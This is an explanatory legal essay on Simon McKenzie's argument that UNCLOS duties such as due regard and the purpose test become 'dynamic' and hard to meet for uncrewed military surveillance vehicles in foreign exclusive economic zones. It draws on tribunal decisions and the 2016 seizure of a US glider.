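# Simon McKenzie on uncrewed vehicles, dynamic legal obligations and military surveillance at sea

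## McKenzie's question and the idea of a dynamic obligation

An uncrewed maritime vehicle (UMV) is a craft that travels on or under the water with no one on board operating it. Navies are investing in UMVs to track submarines, lay mines, patrol straits and gather intelligence. The main treaty on the use of the ocean, the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS), dates from 1982, well before modern uncrewed craft were a realistic concern. Many of its rules assume a captain and crew who can look around, judge what is happening and act accordingly.

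Simon McKenzie, an Australian international lawyer, asked what happens to such rules when nobody is aboard. In *Autonomous Technology and Dynamic Obligations*, McKenzie (2021) used military surveillance in another state's exclusive economic zone (EEZ) as the test case. The EEZ is the belt of water beyond the territorial sea, out to 200 nautical miles from the coast, where the coastal state has rights over resources but not sovereignty. McKenzie defines military surveillance as any collection of information in the ocean by a state's military for military purposes. This includes listening for submarines and measuring the water's temperature and saltiness to predict how sound will travel through it.

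McKenzie argues that the law on this surveillance has a changeable, "dynamic" quality, which will cause trouble for vehicles that use autonomous technology. Whether a mission needs the coastal state's consent can depend on its purpose. The deploying state (the foreign state that sends the UMV) must also have due regard to the coastal state's rights, which means taking account of them when it exercises its own. McKenzie concludes that to meet these demands, a state will have to equip its UMVs to communicate something about their identity and mission, and to respond in some measure to the coastal state's economic and environmental interests.

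McKenzie wrote the article as a research fellow in the Law and the Future of War group at the University of Queensland. The Australian government funded the research through the Defence Cooperative Research Centre for Trusted Autonomous Systems, though a note to the article states that the views are McKenzie's own. Australia is a coastal state with a very large EEZ and also buys UMVs, so it has an interest on each side of the question. McKenzie came to the subject from criminal law and the law of war. According to his University of Queensland staff profile, *Dr Simon McKenzie*, he completed a doctorate in international criminal law at Melbourne in 2018 and had worked as a researcher at the International Criminal Court. He has since written about uncrewed craft several times, including a 2023 article on their immunity from seizure and a 2025 chapter on their navigational rights.

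### The vehicles

UMVs differ so much that a single legal answer for all of them would be surprising. The University of Queensland's *Uncrewed military platforms*, an explainer that McKenzie's research group published in October 2020, describes two very different examples. Sea Hunter, an American vessel for finding and following submarines, is 40 metres long and can reach 27 knots. The prototype sailed from San Diego to Hawaii and back in 2019 without a crew. The Wave Glider, made by Liquid Robotics, is just over 3 metres long and moves at 1.3 knots. It can watch an area, take measurements or relay other devices' signals. The outer edge of an EEZ is 188 nautical miles from the edge of the territorial sea. Sea Hunter could cover that distance in about seven hours at full speed, while a Wave Glider would need six days.

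The method of control also varies. A person on shore or on another ship may steer the vehicle over a radio or satellite link. Operators may instead load a route and a list of tasks before launch, and the vehicle has little capacity to depart from them. In an autonomous vehicle, software chooses the course and the next action using sensor data. Many systems mix these methods, and a vehicle steered remotely on the surface may have to operate without remote control once it dives, because radio waves barely penetrate seawater. The University of Queensland group thinks the law applies far more easily to a remotely controlled device than to a highly autonomous one. That seems right, because a person still makes the decisions under remote control, though from further away.

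When McKenzie wrote, it was uncertain how much autonomy to expect from UMVs. Relying on a 2019 report from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, McKenzie judged that a UMV able to handle the surprises of a spying mission inside foreign territory was "many years away". That estimate is now old, and surveillance in an EEZ is in any case easier than entering a foreign harbour undetected.

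Cheap vehicles that can stay at sea for months let a state afford more surveillance. A crewed survey ship has to go home for food, fuel and rest, and a government that sends one close to a rival's coast puts sailors at risk. A small UMV avoids most of that expense and doesn't endanger the government's own people. McKenzie (2024) observed in *Australia wants navy boats with lots of weapons, but no crew* that it is easier to imagine the United States sending a fleet of uncrewed vessels close to the Chinese coast than risking a crewed one.

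The evidence for this growth was at first mostly plans and press reports. McKenzie (2020), in *International Law and Uncrewed Maritime Vehicles*, pointed to an American proposal for more than 150 surface and underwater UMVs by 2045, and to Singapore's trials of surface craft for patrolling its strait. He also mentioned a UMV that no government claimed after it washed up on a Scottish beach near an important submarine route. The Scottish case illustrates a difficulty that recurs throughout McKenzie's argument. A coastal state that finds a foreign survey ship in its waters can hail the bridge and ask what the ship is doing there, but if it finds a silent three-metre float, it may not know whom to ask.

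More recent writing suggests that the law still does not fit UMVs much better. In *Caught in the Undertow*, a paper for the Center for Global Security Research at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, Baker (2025) hypothesises that UMVs with both civilian and military uses "chafe against maritime law" when states employ them in the grey zone between peace and war.

### Who may watch whom, and where

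UNCLOS divides the ocean into zones, and a coastal state's powers weaken with distance from its shore. The closest zone, the territorial sea, may extend up to 12 nautical miles from the baseline, normally the low-water line along the coast. The coastal state has sovereignty there under Article 2, but foreign ships have a right of innocent passage, which lets them travel through without prejudicing the coastal state's peace, good order or security. Article 19 lists activities that make passage non-innocent, including "any act aimed at collecting information" to the prejudice of the coastal state's defence or security, and any research or survey work (text from *United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea* on InforMEA, the United Nations' portal for environmental treaties). A foreign navy therefore has no right to conduct surveillance in the territorial sea without permission, and Article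 25 allows the coastal state to take the necessary steps to stop it.

The high seas begin where the EEZ ends. No state has sovereignty over them, and every state has freedom of navigation there. Navies may watch and listen as long as they have due regard for the interests of other states using the same freedoms.

The EEZ lies between the two and combines features of both. Article 55 of the *United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea 1982*, as reproduced in the Irish Statute Book, subjects the zone to a "specific legal regime" in which the treaty governs both the coastal state's rights and other states' freedoms. Under Article 56, the coastal state has sovereign rights over natural resources such as fish, oil and gas, and jurisdiction over marine scientific research and the protection of the marine environment. Under Article 58, other states keep the high-seas freedoms of navigation and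 overflight, and other lawful uses of the sea related to them. The coastal state may watch its own zone, but the treaty has no express rule on whether a foreign military may do so. Some states read the treaty as generally allowing such activities (the permissive reading), while others read it as barring them or requiring consent (the restrictive reading). McKenzie's test case involves this disputed kind of surveillance.

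### What makes an obligation dynamic

In the abstract of *Autonomous Technology and Dynamic Obligations*, McKenzie puts the word "dynamic" in quotation marks and uses it for two features of the law. The law's application depends on the intent behind a vessel's operation, and the law includes the duty of due regard. McKenzie does not formally define a dynamic obligation, but this usage suggests a working definition: a duty whose content depends on the situation and the rights at stake, and which a state can meet in several ways.

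A rule that lacks both properties makes the idea clearer. Article 20 requires submarines "and other underwater vehicles" in the territorial sea to navigate on the surface and show their flag. The requirement is the same in every territorial sea and every season, whoever else is nearby, and there is only one way to comply. An engineer could build compliance into an underwater UMV almost completely. The vehicle would need to track its position against the charted boundary of the territorial sea, then surface and display a flag when it crossed into that sea. States sometimes dispute where the boundary runs, but the operators can decide which line to respect before launch.

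Even this fixed rule depends on where the vehicle is, but Article 20 itself names that fact and prescribes the response, which a dynamic obligation does not. Some rules fall in between, such as a requirement McKenzie mentions in the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, the main treaty on ship safety, that human control of the steering must be immediately possible where traffic is dense. Whether the requirement applies depends on the surroundings, but the response it calls for stays the same. Due regard leaves the response open too. A navy whose UMV is approaching a fishing ground might route it around the nets, delay the mission until the boats have gone, or warn the coastal state in advance. Any of these might be enough in one case and too little in another.

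The purpose test, which separates military surveillance from marine scientific research, is dynamic in a somewhat different sense. Strictly speaking, it determines which obligations apply and is not itself an obligation. Marine scientific research in an EEZ needs the coastal state's consent, but military surveillance, on the permissive reading, does not, and the same instrument on the same UMV can be used for either. An observer who recorded every movement of the vehicle might still be unable to tell which rules governed it. McKenzie's title therefore covers two problems. The purpose test turns on what the people who planned the mission intended, which others may be unable to observe, while due regard depends on conditions at sea that may not be known when the mission begins.

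Although McKenzie does not do so, it is useful to distinguish dynamic duties from continuing ones, because a duty can be one without being the other. A duty to keep a ship's flag displayed throughout a voyage, for example, would last for weeks, but its content would never change, and the crew could meet it by bolting the flagpole in place. A government's duty to consult its neighbour before deciding where to hold a naval exercise would be dynamic, because how much consultation is enough depends on what the neighbour stands to lose. But that duty would end once the government made its decision, and officials could carry out all of it at their desks.

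A months-long UMV mission raises both difficulties together. A navy might send a Wave Glider into a foreign EEZ in March, after checking that the area is empty. In May a fishing season opens there, and in June an oil company moves in a survey vessel towing long cables of underwater microphones. Even if the navy planned faultlessly in March, the coastal state's interests in the area have since changed. Either the vehicle's operators or the vehicle itself must notice the change and respond during the mission. If a state owed due regard only at the planning stage, the absence of a crew would hardly matter. The difficulty McKenzie identifies is therefore most serious when the duty lasts as long as the vehicle is in the zone and the vehicle is out of contact with its operators for much of that time.

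### Whether the vehicle has to be a ship

The year before the article on dynamic obligations, McKenzie (2020) addressed a more basic question in *When Is a Ship a Ship?*. UNCLOS gives most of its navigational rights to "ships" and "vessels" but defines neither word, and McKenzie asked whether these categories, and the narrower one of "warship", require people on board. A UMV that is not a ship would have fewer navigational rights, and the state that owns it might be unable to claim sovereign immunity, which protects a state's public vessels from seizure by other states.

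In the abstract of the preprint, which the ARDC, Australia's national research data organisation, lists among his works, McKenzie concludes that the better interpretation of "ship" includes both remotely controlled and autonomous UMVs. He presents this as an example of evolutionary interpretation, in which the meaning of a treaty's general terms can develop as the world changes. In a later article for a general readership, he also argues that the treaty calls for a broad idea of what a ship is because its makers designed it as a constitution for the ocean, with a very broad scope.

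Veal, Tsimplis and Serdy read the word more narrowly in *The legal status and operation of unmanned maritime vehicles*, warning that many UMVs may fall outside the definition of a ship and so lack rights of navigation under UNCLOS. The disagreement probably matters more for a Wave Glider than for Sea Hunter, which looks and behaves like a ship in every respect except that no one is on the bridge.

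"Warship" is harder, because UNCLOS does define it. Under Article 29 a warship must, among other things, be under the command of a commissioned officer and have a crew under armed forces discipline. Only warships may exercise belligerent rights, such as attacking enemy vessels or enforcing a blockade. In 2020 McKenzie thought that UMVs would have more difficulty meeting these requirements. By 2024 McKenzie was stressing the history behind them. Nineteenth-century states wanted to distinguish their own warships from privateers, the private ships that governments licensed to attack enemy trade, and the references to command and crew showed that a state controlled the vessel. If the purpose is to ensure state control, an officer ashore might be enough. This is a reasonable account of why the definition exists, but McKenzie acknowledges that on a plain reading of the article a vessel with no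 one aboard cannot be a warship.

The argument about surveillance in the EEZ does not depend on settling any of this. Article 17 gives the right of innocent passage through the territorial sea to "ships of all States", but the EEZ provisions refer to states directly. Article 58 preserves the freedoms of "all States" in the zone and places the duty of due regard on states, whatever equipment they use. McKenzie notes that due regard applies to a wider range of devices than those that carry out surveillance. The consent requirement for marine scientific research likewise applies to the research itself, and the treaty has separate provisions for research equipment that is not a ship.

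Whether a UMV is a ship still matters. Article 58 gives the operation of ships as an example of the uses it protects, so if the UMV is not a ship, the deploying state will find it harder to show that the vehicle's presence is lawful, and its claim to immunity will be weaker if the coastal state removes the vehicle from the water. But if the deploying state asserts any right under the treaty to operate the vehicle in the zone, it owes the coastal state due regard in doing so.

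## Due regard and the secrecy of surveillance

On the permissive reading, a foreign navy may send a UMV into another state's EEZ to collect military information, but UNCLOS still limits how it acts there. Article 58(3) requires states using the zone to have due regard to "the rights and duties of the coastal State" and to comply with the laws that state has adopted in line with the treaty. Article 56(2) requires the coastal state to have due regard to other states' rights, for example when it licenses a gas field or closes a fishery. Neither article specifies whose rights come first. *Military Activities*, a chapter from Cambridge University Press on naval uses of the EEZ, concludes that neither side has general priority and that each must act in good faith and with due regard for the other.

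McKenzie argues that the deploying state must have due regard to the coastal state's economic and environmental rights, but not to its security interests. This exclusion is significant because security is presumably the coastal state's main concern when a foreign glider is recording the sound of its submarines.

The treaty's wording supports McKenzie. Article 58(3) protects "rights and duties", and Article 56 does not list security among the rights it gives the coastal state. Article 87, the corresponding rule for the high seas, protects other states' "interests", which is a broader term. The limit also makes practical sense, because almost any useful surveillance harms the coastal state's security to some degree. A duty to avoid such harm would come close to requiring that state's consent.

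Supporters of the restrictive reading can reply that security interests exist in the zone even though the treaty's part on the EEZ does not list them. *Military Activities* maintains this, and says that both coastal and foreign states claim and protect such interests. A coastal state can add that the treaty reserves the seas for peaceful purposes and forbids threats of force, and that a foreign navy charting submarine routes is preparing to fight it. The international lawyer Makoto Seta (2025) observes in *UNCLOS during Armed Conflict* that neither Article 56(2) nor Article 58(3) limits "rights and duties" to those that UNCLOS creates. A coastal state might therefore rely on a right from general international law, such as its right to be free from threats of force.

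This helps the restrictive side only if the surveillance infringes such a right. A UMV rehearsing an attack on a naval base might do so. It is much harder to identify a right infringed by a device listening quietly in waters outside the coastal state's sovereignty. McKenzie's limit therefore seems right for ordinary surveillance, provided it excludes security interests but not legal rights that concern security.

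### What the tribunals decided

The leading decision on due regard concerns the Chagos Archipelago in the Indian Ocean. Britain detached the islands from Mauritius, then its colony, in 1965, and promised, among other things, that fishing rights would remain available to Mauritius as far as practicable. According to a press release from the Permanent Court of Arbitration (PCA), *Chagos Marine Protected Area Arbitration (Mauritius v. United Kingdom)* (2015), the dispute concerned a marine protected area that Britain established around the archipelago on 1 April 2010. The protected area ended commercial fishing there.

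The tribunal found that the United Kingdom had breached Article 56(2). British officials had held only limited talks with Mauritius and had led it to expect further talks, but the government declared the protected area before holding them. It had consulted much more carefully with the United States, which has a military base on one of the islands.

The tribunal declined to find any "universal rule of conduct" in the words "due regard". A state does not have to avoid every impairment of another's rights, but it cannot simply note those rights and carry on. How much regard it owes depends on the nature and importance of the rights, how much the planned activity is expected to impair them, the nature and importance of that activity, and the availability of alternatives. The tribunal added that in most cases this assessment will involve "at least some consultation" with the state that holds the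 rights.

The Chagos case concerned the due regard that the United Kingdom owed as the coastal state under Article 56(2), whereas McKenzie is concerned with the due regard owed to the coastal state under Article 58(3). The difference matters little, because both articles use the same phrase, and the tribunal in the South China Sea case, which the Philippines brought against China, relied on the Chagos reasoning when it applied Article 58(3) in 2016.

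An earlier judgment left states more freedom. In *Bay of Bengal (Judgment of 14 March 2012)*, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) drew a boundary between Bangladesh and Myanmar that produced a small "grey area" on Bangladesh's side of the line, more than 200 nautical miles from Bangladesh but within 200 of Myanmar. Bangladesh had rights over the seabed there, and Myanmar kept its EEZ rights in the water above. ITLOS held that each must exercise its rights with due regard to the other's. It mentioned specific agreements and cooperative arrangements as possible means, but let the parties decide which measures were appropriate.

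The ITLOS judgment supports McKenzie's description of due regard as a duty that states can meet in several ways, but it gives less support to a state that wants to choose how to meet it on its own. The tribunal left that choice to two neighbouring states that knew about each other's activities, and in both of its examples the two states talk to each other.

McKenzie also draws on two decisions about fishing, which need more careful reading because they concern due diligence as well as due regard. Due diligence is a duty to make serious efforts to control someone else's conduct. In an April 2015 advisory opinion to a fisheries commission of seven West African states, ITLOS said that a state must take the necessary measures to prevent ships flying its flag from fishing illegally in another state's EEZ. The state must do its utmost, but it does not have to guarantee success.

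The South China Sea tribunal applied that standard to events in May 2013, when Chinese government ships accompanied Chinese vessels fishing at Mischief Reef and Second Thomas Shoal, in the Philippines' EEZ. The tribunal held that China had tolerated the fishing and failed to exercise due diligence to prevent it, and had therefore failed to show due regard for the Philippines' rights over its fisheries.

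A state shows due regard partly by exercising due diligence over private ships. But when a navy's own UMV tears a fishing net, the conduct is the state's own, and the state cannot answer that it made reasonable efforts to supervise an independent shipowner. The fishing decisions fit a contractor's vehicle better than a naval one. A reader of McKenzie who concluded from them that a state need only supervise its UMVs diligently would be setting the standard too low.

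The South China Sea award does support McKenzie's argument that the duty of due regard continues throughout a UMV's mission, and it is better authority for this than the Chagos award. Chinese government ships were present during the fishing, and the tribunal faulted China for what they tolerated. The Chagos dispute was about a decision that officials made in London, so by itself it might suggest that due regard is mainly a matter of planning.

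The *Enrica Lexie* award of 2020, which McKenzie does not discuss, has some bearing on due regard. In February 2012 two Italian marines guarding an oil tanker off Kerala killed two fishermen when they fired on an Indian fishing boat, the *St Antony*, which they took for a pirate vessel. India argued, among other things, that Italy had breached Article 58(3). The tribunal rejected that claim, but held that Italy had violated the boat's freedom of navigation. Even fatal harm to people fishing in the zone may therefore breach freedom of navigation rather than due regard. This fits McKenzie's view that due regard protects a limited set of coastal state rights. The award offers no guidance on consultation before a planned mission, because the shooting was a sudden reaction to a supposed attack.

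### Consultation against secrecy

To consult the coastal state, a navy would normally have to reveal something about what it plans to do, where and when, which could ruin the mission. A coastal state that knows a glider is listening off a certain headland can reroute its submarines or collect the glider. The Chagos tribunal's expectation of consultation therefore conflicts with the purpose of much military surveillance.

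McKenzie's answer to the conflict has two main claims: consultation is unnecessary where the risk to protected rights is minimal, and a state that balances the interests alone owes greater care. With the intermediate steps filled in, the argument runs as follows:

1. The deploying state has a right to conduct military surveillance in the zone.
2. In exercising that right, it must have due regard to the coastal state's economic and environmental rights.
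3. Due regard calls for consultation in most cases, but not in every case.
4. Consultation would deprive the surveillance of much of its value.
5. Where the risk to the protected rights is minimal, the deploying state may therefore proceed without consultation.
6. A state that balances the interests alone and in secret must take greater care than one that consults.

The first step depends on the permissive reading, and the second on the limit discussed above. The third follows closely from the Chagos award, since "the majority of cases" implies exceptions.

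The fourth step is true of some missions and doubtful for others. Tracking a submarine requires secrecy. A UMV that measures temperature and salinity over several months would probably record the same figures if the coastal state knew about it, although the choice of area might reveal something about the navy's plans. McKenzie's argument therefore works only where secrecy matters to the particular mission, and a government should not be able to avoid consultation by calling every measurement secret.

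The sixth step is McKenzie's own inference, since the Chagos tribunal did not list secrecy among its factors, but it is a sensible one. Consultation is partly a way to learn what the coastal state knows, such as when its fishing seasons open and where its survey ships will be working. A navy that chooses not to consult still needs this information, so it has to search published notices, study the fishing traffic and leave a wider margin for error.

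Most of the difficulty lies in the fifth step, because the deploying state decides for itself whether the risk is minimal. It wants the intelligence, and the coastal state bears the damage if it underestimates the risk. The Chagos award gives reason to distrust this arrangement. The tribunal criticised British officials for assuming that the protected area would benefit Mauritius without confirming this with Mauritius. A navy makes a similar assumption when it privately concludes that its UMV poses no danger to local fishing fleets.

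A court is also unlikely to correct the mistake, because Article 298(1)(b) lets states opt out of compulsory dispute settlement for disputes about military activities. In any case, the coastal state cannot complain about a mission it never discovers, and it may learn of a UMV only when a trawler hauls it up.

The effects of new devices are also poorly known. A navy can estimate the chance that one glider will foul a net, but it has much less experience of dozens operating in the same fishing ground for a year, with some sinking along with their batteries. The whole programme might pose more than a minimal risk even if each mission does not, so a state that assessed each launch separately could miss most of the harm.

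These objections narrow McKenzie's argument but don't defeat it. The navy needs evidence that the risk is minimal, and it has to assess the whole programme as well as the single vehicle. If it doesn't know how a device affects fish or fishing gear, it has no basis for calling the risk minimal, and the case for consultation is stronger.

### Live firing and a passive glider

Two activities in the same fishing ground show how much the result can vary. In one, a warship fires live shells at a floating target for two days. In the other, a passive glider, which listens without emitting sound, drifts through for a week. The table applies the Chagos factors to both and adds the disadvantages of giving notice.

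| What to weigh | Live firing | Passive glider |
|---|---|---|
| Rights at stake | The coastal state's right to manage and exploit its fish | The same |
| Expected impairment | Boats must leave the area; shells and debris may damage gear or the seabed | A net may catch the glider, or a boat may strike it |
| Importance of the activity | High for training | High if it finds a submarine |
| Alternatives | Another area, or the same one after the season | A detour around the nets; the submarine's route is fixed by someone else |
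| Cost of giving notice | Low, since safety warnings are part of such exercises | High, since the target can avoid the area |

For the live firing, every consideration except the importance of the training favours consultation. The glider is close to the strongest case for McKenzie's exception. A UMV that uses powerful active sonar falls between the two, because its sound may disturb whales and fish over a wide area. It may be as small and secret as the glider, but the navy would need to study its effects before calling them minimal.

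The amount of regard that the deploying state owes depends on how its activity affects the coastal state's rights. The absence of a crew instead affects whether the state can comply, by noticing the nets and making the detour, so it does not appear in the table.

### Environmental assessment and Article 236

Article 206 of UNCLOS separately requires a state to assess the effects of a planned activity, as far as practicable, and report the results if it has reasonable grounds for believing that the activity may cause substantial pollution or significant harm to the marine environment. A single glider is unlikely to reach that threshold, but a long sonar programme might, and the reporting requirement would then raise the problem of secrecy again.

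Article 236 largely removes the problem for navies by exempting warships, naval auxiliaries and other state vessels on non-commercial service from the treaty's provisions on protecting the marine environment. Each state must still take measures to ensure that these vessels act consistently with the treaty "so far as is reasonable and practicable", but it need not adopt measures that impair their operations.

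A state that relies on Article 236 still faces two difficulties. First, the exemption covers vessels and aircraft, so a government that denies that its small UMV is a vessel, perhaps to avoid the rules that apply to ships, weakens its claim to the exemption. Second, Article 58(3) is in the treaty's part on the EEZ, not its part on the marine environment, so a navy that is free of the formal duty to assess and report can still owe due regard to the coastal state's environmental jurisdiction. The navy must estimate the expected impairment in order to weigh it, so it will need some internal assessment anyway. McKenzie's demand for greater care also supports making one.

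### Due regard in armed conflict

McKenzie's argument concerns peacetime. Once states are at war, the law of naval warfare applies too, and two expert manuals, neither binding on states, differ on whether a belligerent (a state taking part in the war) still owes due regard to a neutral state in that state's EEZ. Paragraph 12 of the *San Remo Manual on International Law Applicable to Armed Conflicts at Sea* (1994), which legal and naval experts drafted for the International Institute of Humanitarian Law, includes this duty. The *Newport Manual on the Law of Naval Warfare*, which a group working under the US Naval War College published in 2023, treats due regard for the coastal state's rights as a peacetime standard. Its wartime standard is that belligerents should "respect" neutral states' rights, but only where this is consistent with military necessity and operational requirements.

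James Kraska, who co-wrote the Newport Manual, defends its position in *The Obligation of "Due Regard" in the EEZ during Armed Conflict at Sea* (2025), arguing that the peacetime duty does not constrain hostile operations in a neutral state's EEZ. Seta takes a middle position, arguing that due regard still applies but that military necessity and the other principles of the law of war change what it requires. Seta's view fits the Chagos tribunal's flexible account of the duty better than Kraska's does, although there is little evidence of what navies do in practice.

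The disagreement became more pressing in 2026, when an American submarine torpedoed the Iranian frigate *IRIS Dena* in neutral Sri Lanka's EEZ, about 40 nautical miles offshore. Liliansa (2026), in *Armed Conflict Spillover into Neutral Exclusive Economic Zones*, reports that Sri Lanka had to mount a large rescue operation, saving 32 people and recovering more than 80 bodies. Both manuals allow belligerents to fight in a neutral state's EEZ, but they differ over whether the attacker must weigh that state's rights against its own military aims. Liliansa suggests that the Newport Manual's "respect" is the lower standard.

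The conflict between notice and secrecy also arises in war, most clearly with naval mines. The San Remo Manual requires a belligerent that lays mines in a neutral state's EEZ to notify that state. Seta points out that notification could give the enemy information about the belligerent's mining strategy. The Hague Convention VIII of 1907 deals with this by letting belligerents delay their warnings until "military exigencies permit". Of the ten military manuals that Seta compares, those of Canada, Denmark, New Zealand, Norway and Spain require notice to the neutral coastal state, while those of Australia, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States do not.

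## How a state can comply with no crew on board

On a crewed survey ship, the officer on watch carries out much of what due regard requires. The officer answers the radio when a coastguard crew asks what the ship is doing, recognises that the lights ahead belong to fishing boats, and alters course to avoid their nets. A navy that sends a UMV instead must handle these tasks another way or show that the mission can do without them.

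The capabilities McKenzie asks for in the 2021 article closely match that officer's work. A UMV should carry markings and signals that identify its state and show its military purpose. It should also have some awareness of its surroundings and some ability to respond to the coastal state's economic and environmental interests. The signal of military purpose matters because a coastguard crew that finds an unexplained sensor has reason to suspect unauthorised research.

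### What the law requires and what is prudent

The article's abstract presents these capabilities as requirements, but the body is more lenient and would allow a vehicle that cannot respond to its surroundings into the zone if the deploying state understands its likely effects. The lenient version fits the treaty better, because the duty of due regard falls on the state that launches the vehicle. A navy can take account of a fishery through planners with charts, an operator at a screen or software on the vehicle, and the treaty does not require any particular one of these methods.

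Article 262 of UNCLOS requires equipment used for marine scientific research to bear markings that identify its state of registry, and to have adequate warning signals. UNCLOS has no equivalent article for military equipment, so a navy has no express duty to mark a float identical to one that a university would have to mark. Ships fly flags and warships carry external marks, but a small glider may be neither a ship nor a warship. The duty of due regard might require markings where an unmarked device would endanger boats. Otherwise the navy can choose whether to mark its equipment, and it has good reason to, since markings help it prove ownership and claim immunity.

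The requirement to monitor a vehicle's surroundings has a firmer legal basis for some vehicles. The international collision regulations require every vessel to keep a proper lookout by sight and hearing. If a UMV counts as a vessel under those rules, its operators need some substitute for eyes and ears whenever it is on the surface, whether or not the coastal state has any interest nearby.

The abstract of McKenzie (2025), in *The Future of Ocean Technology and Navigational Rights*, argues that uncrewed craft can exercise navigational rights in foreign territorial seas without real difficulty. Designers must make sure the craft can travel on the surface and switch off some of their sensors. Designers should also let the coastal state communicate with the craft or, "at the very least", tell the state how to reach a responsible person or organisation with a question or complaint.

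If contact details can be enough in waters where the coastal state is sovereign, it is hard to see why a vehicle should need more identification in the EEZ. But the comparison is imperfect, because a telephone number on the hull might reveal something a foreign navy may lawfully keep secret in the EEZ, but not in the territorial sea, where it may not spy at all. A telephone number also doesn't help the fishing boats if the person who answers cannot reach the vehicle.

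### Gliders near a fishing ground

Suppose a navy launches twelve gliders in a foreign EEZ to measure temperature and salinity for four months. The gliders have no propellers. They sink and rise by changing their buoyancy, and their wings turn that motion into forward travel at about half a knot. They surface every six hours to fix their position and exchange messages by satellite. Their route stays 15 nautical miles from a fishing ground that is closed when they launch. In the ninth week, the coastal state opens the season early, eighty boats arrive, and a current of one and a half knots starts to carry three of the gliders towards them.

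The navy could have relied on planning. Its staff would have looked up past seasons, studied the currents, left a margin around the ground and perhaps kept a recovery vessel on call. This is the cheapest method, and it may be all that due regard requires for a short mission in empty water. It fails here because nobody can forecast a current nine weeks ahead with much confidence, and because the early opening was in no published notice when the gliders left, although consultation might have revealed it.

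A remote operator could notice the change from satellite data or the boats' tracking signals, but would have difficulty contacting the glider. O'Connor (2026), in *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk*, quotes Bruce Jones of the Brookings Institution, an American research institute, on the "basic problems of physics" that limit the distance, speed and volume of communication with an underwater vehicle. Sound travels through water where radio does not, but it carries little data and can reveal the sender. O'Connor also reports that underwater drones need software that limits contact with their operators to work quietly over long distances. Some of the limit on contact is therefore a design choice, which a navy could change by making the mission harder to carry out.

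In the example, a glider heading the same way as the current covers 12 nautical miles between two contacts. At the next contact, it may be only 3 miles from the boats. It can't turn back against a current three times its own speed, and in the two hours before it arrives it can move only about a mile to the side. The operator can still order it to stay below the nets, if the water is deep enough, or send a vessel to pick it up. The navy can also warn the coastal state. Someone must have the authority to choose among these options. Baker, in the paper on maritime law and the grey zone, notes studies in which remote operators were unsure whom to consult when something abnormal happened.

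On-board software needs no communications link. A glider with an underwater microphone could detect engines and winches, then dive or turn away. But a net hanging still in the water makes no sound, and the software cannot determine from engine noise whether the coastal state has closed an area to protect spawning fish. The navy may also have good reason to restrict such software, because a glider sent to listen for ships would be of little use if it moved away whenever it detected one.

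A sensible navy would combine the three methods. Planners would draw a boundary around the fishing ground, the software would keep the glider outside it where possible, and the operator would redraw the boundary at each contact. McKenzie offers no formula for the margin, but the example suggests a rough test. The vehicle should be far enough from anything it might harm that the operator still has time to act after the longest expected gap in contact. More frequent contact would permit a smaller margin, though each trip to the surface makes the glider easier to find.

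In this example, a navy that planned carefully but was surprised by the early fishing season has probably not breached its duty of due regard up to that point. Once its operator knows about the boats, doing nothing is much harder to defend. If the navy chose to run a four-month mission near a fishing ground with a vehicle it could not redirect, it cannot use that as an excuse, because it accepted the limitation when planning the mission.

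### Whether identification gives the mission away

Announcing a vehicle's purpose on a metal plate on the hull would compromise covert surveillance much less than using a radio beacon or an acoustic signal throughout the mission. Either signal would let the coastal state follow the vehicle, whereas nobody can read the plate until they have found the vehicle, and by then most of the secrecy has gone.

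One arrangement in between is for the vehicle to stay silent while it works and turn on a light and a beacon if it develops a fault or surfaces among other craft. This would protect fishing crews when the danger is greatest, and the navy would lose secrecy only when the mission was already in trouble.

The plate does remove deniability. A government may prefer losing a glider to admitting that it was listening off a neighbour's coast, but this is a political interest, and it is hard to find a right to anonymous surveillance in UNCLOS. A government that refuses to acknowledge a vehicle would also find it hard to demand its return. However, the plate cannot prove the vehicle's purpose, because anyone can stamp "military" on a research instrument. McKenzie's signals therefore help a coastal state identify the owner more than verify the mission.

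### What the coastal state can do

A coastal state that finds a foreign military UMV in its EEZ may watch it, photograph it, publish the photographs, protest to the government responsible and demand compensation for any damage. It may board and arrest ships in the zone mainly to protect its fisheries and other resources, but not foreign warships or government ships on non-commercial service, which have sovereign immunity. If such a ship fails to show due regard, the coastal state can seek a remedy from the state that sent it.

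Immunity is less certain for a device that is not a ship. According to The Strategist's *How should the law treat underwater maritime autonomous vehicles?* (2023), international law has not entirely settled whether such state property is immune. The United States maintains that it is, and has accused China and Iran of violating that immunity. Indonesian fishers have caught gliders believed to be Chinese, but China apparently did not protest when Indonesia kept one. China's silence may reflect embarrassment more than a legal view, so it is weak evidence that China thinks gliders lack immunity.

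State responsibility does not depend on whether the device is a ship, or on whether a sailor or a program was steering. But the injured state must still show a breach, and a torn net proves only damage. Under Article 58(3), a breach depends on whether the navy took proper account of the fishery before and during the mission, and the navy itself holds the records that would show this.

A malfunction would seldom be a complete defence. The general law of state responsibility excuses a state when an irresistible force or unforeseen event makes compliance materially impossible, but not when the state had assumed the risk of that event. Batteries fail and satellite links drop often enough that a navy should plan for both. But the coastal state first has to know whose vehicle it was, and Baker points out that without attribution a victim has very few ways to respond.

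### The seizures of 2016 and 2026

McKenzie expects that seizing a cheap vehicle with no one aboard will have lower political stakes than seizing a crewed ship. The best-known case supports this. On 15 December 2016, the USNS *Bowditch*, an American naval survey ship, was recovering two gliders about 50 nautical miles northwest of Subic Bay in the Philippines. Cronk reports in *Chinese Seize U.S. Navy Underwater Drone in South China Sea* that a Chinese navy ship launched a small boat and took one of the gliders.

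An American official said the glider bore a notice in English identifying it as US property and forbidding its removal from the water, according to the Reuters report in The Express Tribune's *South China sea* (2016). The *Bowditch*'s crew repeatedly radioed demands for its return. The only reply was that the Chinese ship was "returning to normal operations", according to 6abc's *US Demands Return of Drone Seized by Chinese*. China later said that its boat had found "an unidentified device" and removed it to protect passing vessels, according to *New technologies and the law of naval warfare* (2019). The markings and a crew within radio range did not prevent the seizure, but they made China's explanation harder to believe.

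China returned the glider on 19 December. Cook (2016), in *Statement by Pentagon Press Secretary Peter Cook on Return*, called the glider a "sovereign immune vessel" that had just completed a pre-programmed military survey. Nobody was hurt, and the dispute ended within days. Good Authority's *So China seized a U.S. drone submarine?* (2016) read the seizure as a way to show displeasure at American reconnaissance without endangering personnel or giving Washington a reason to escalate. It predicted that governments would do this more often.

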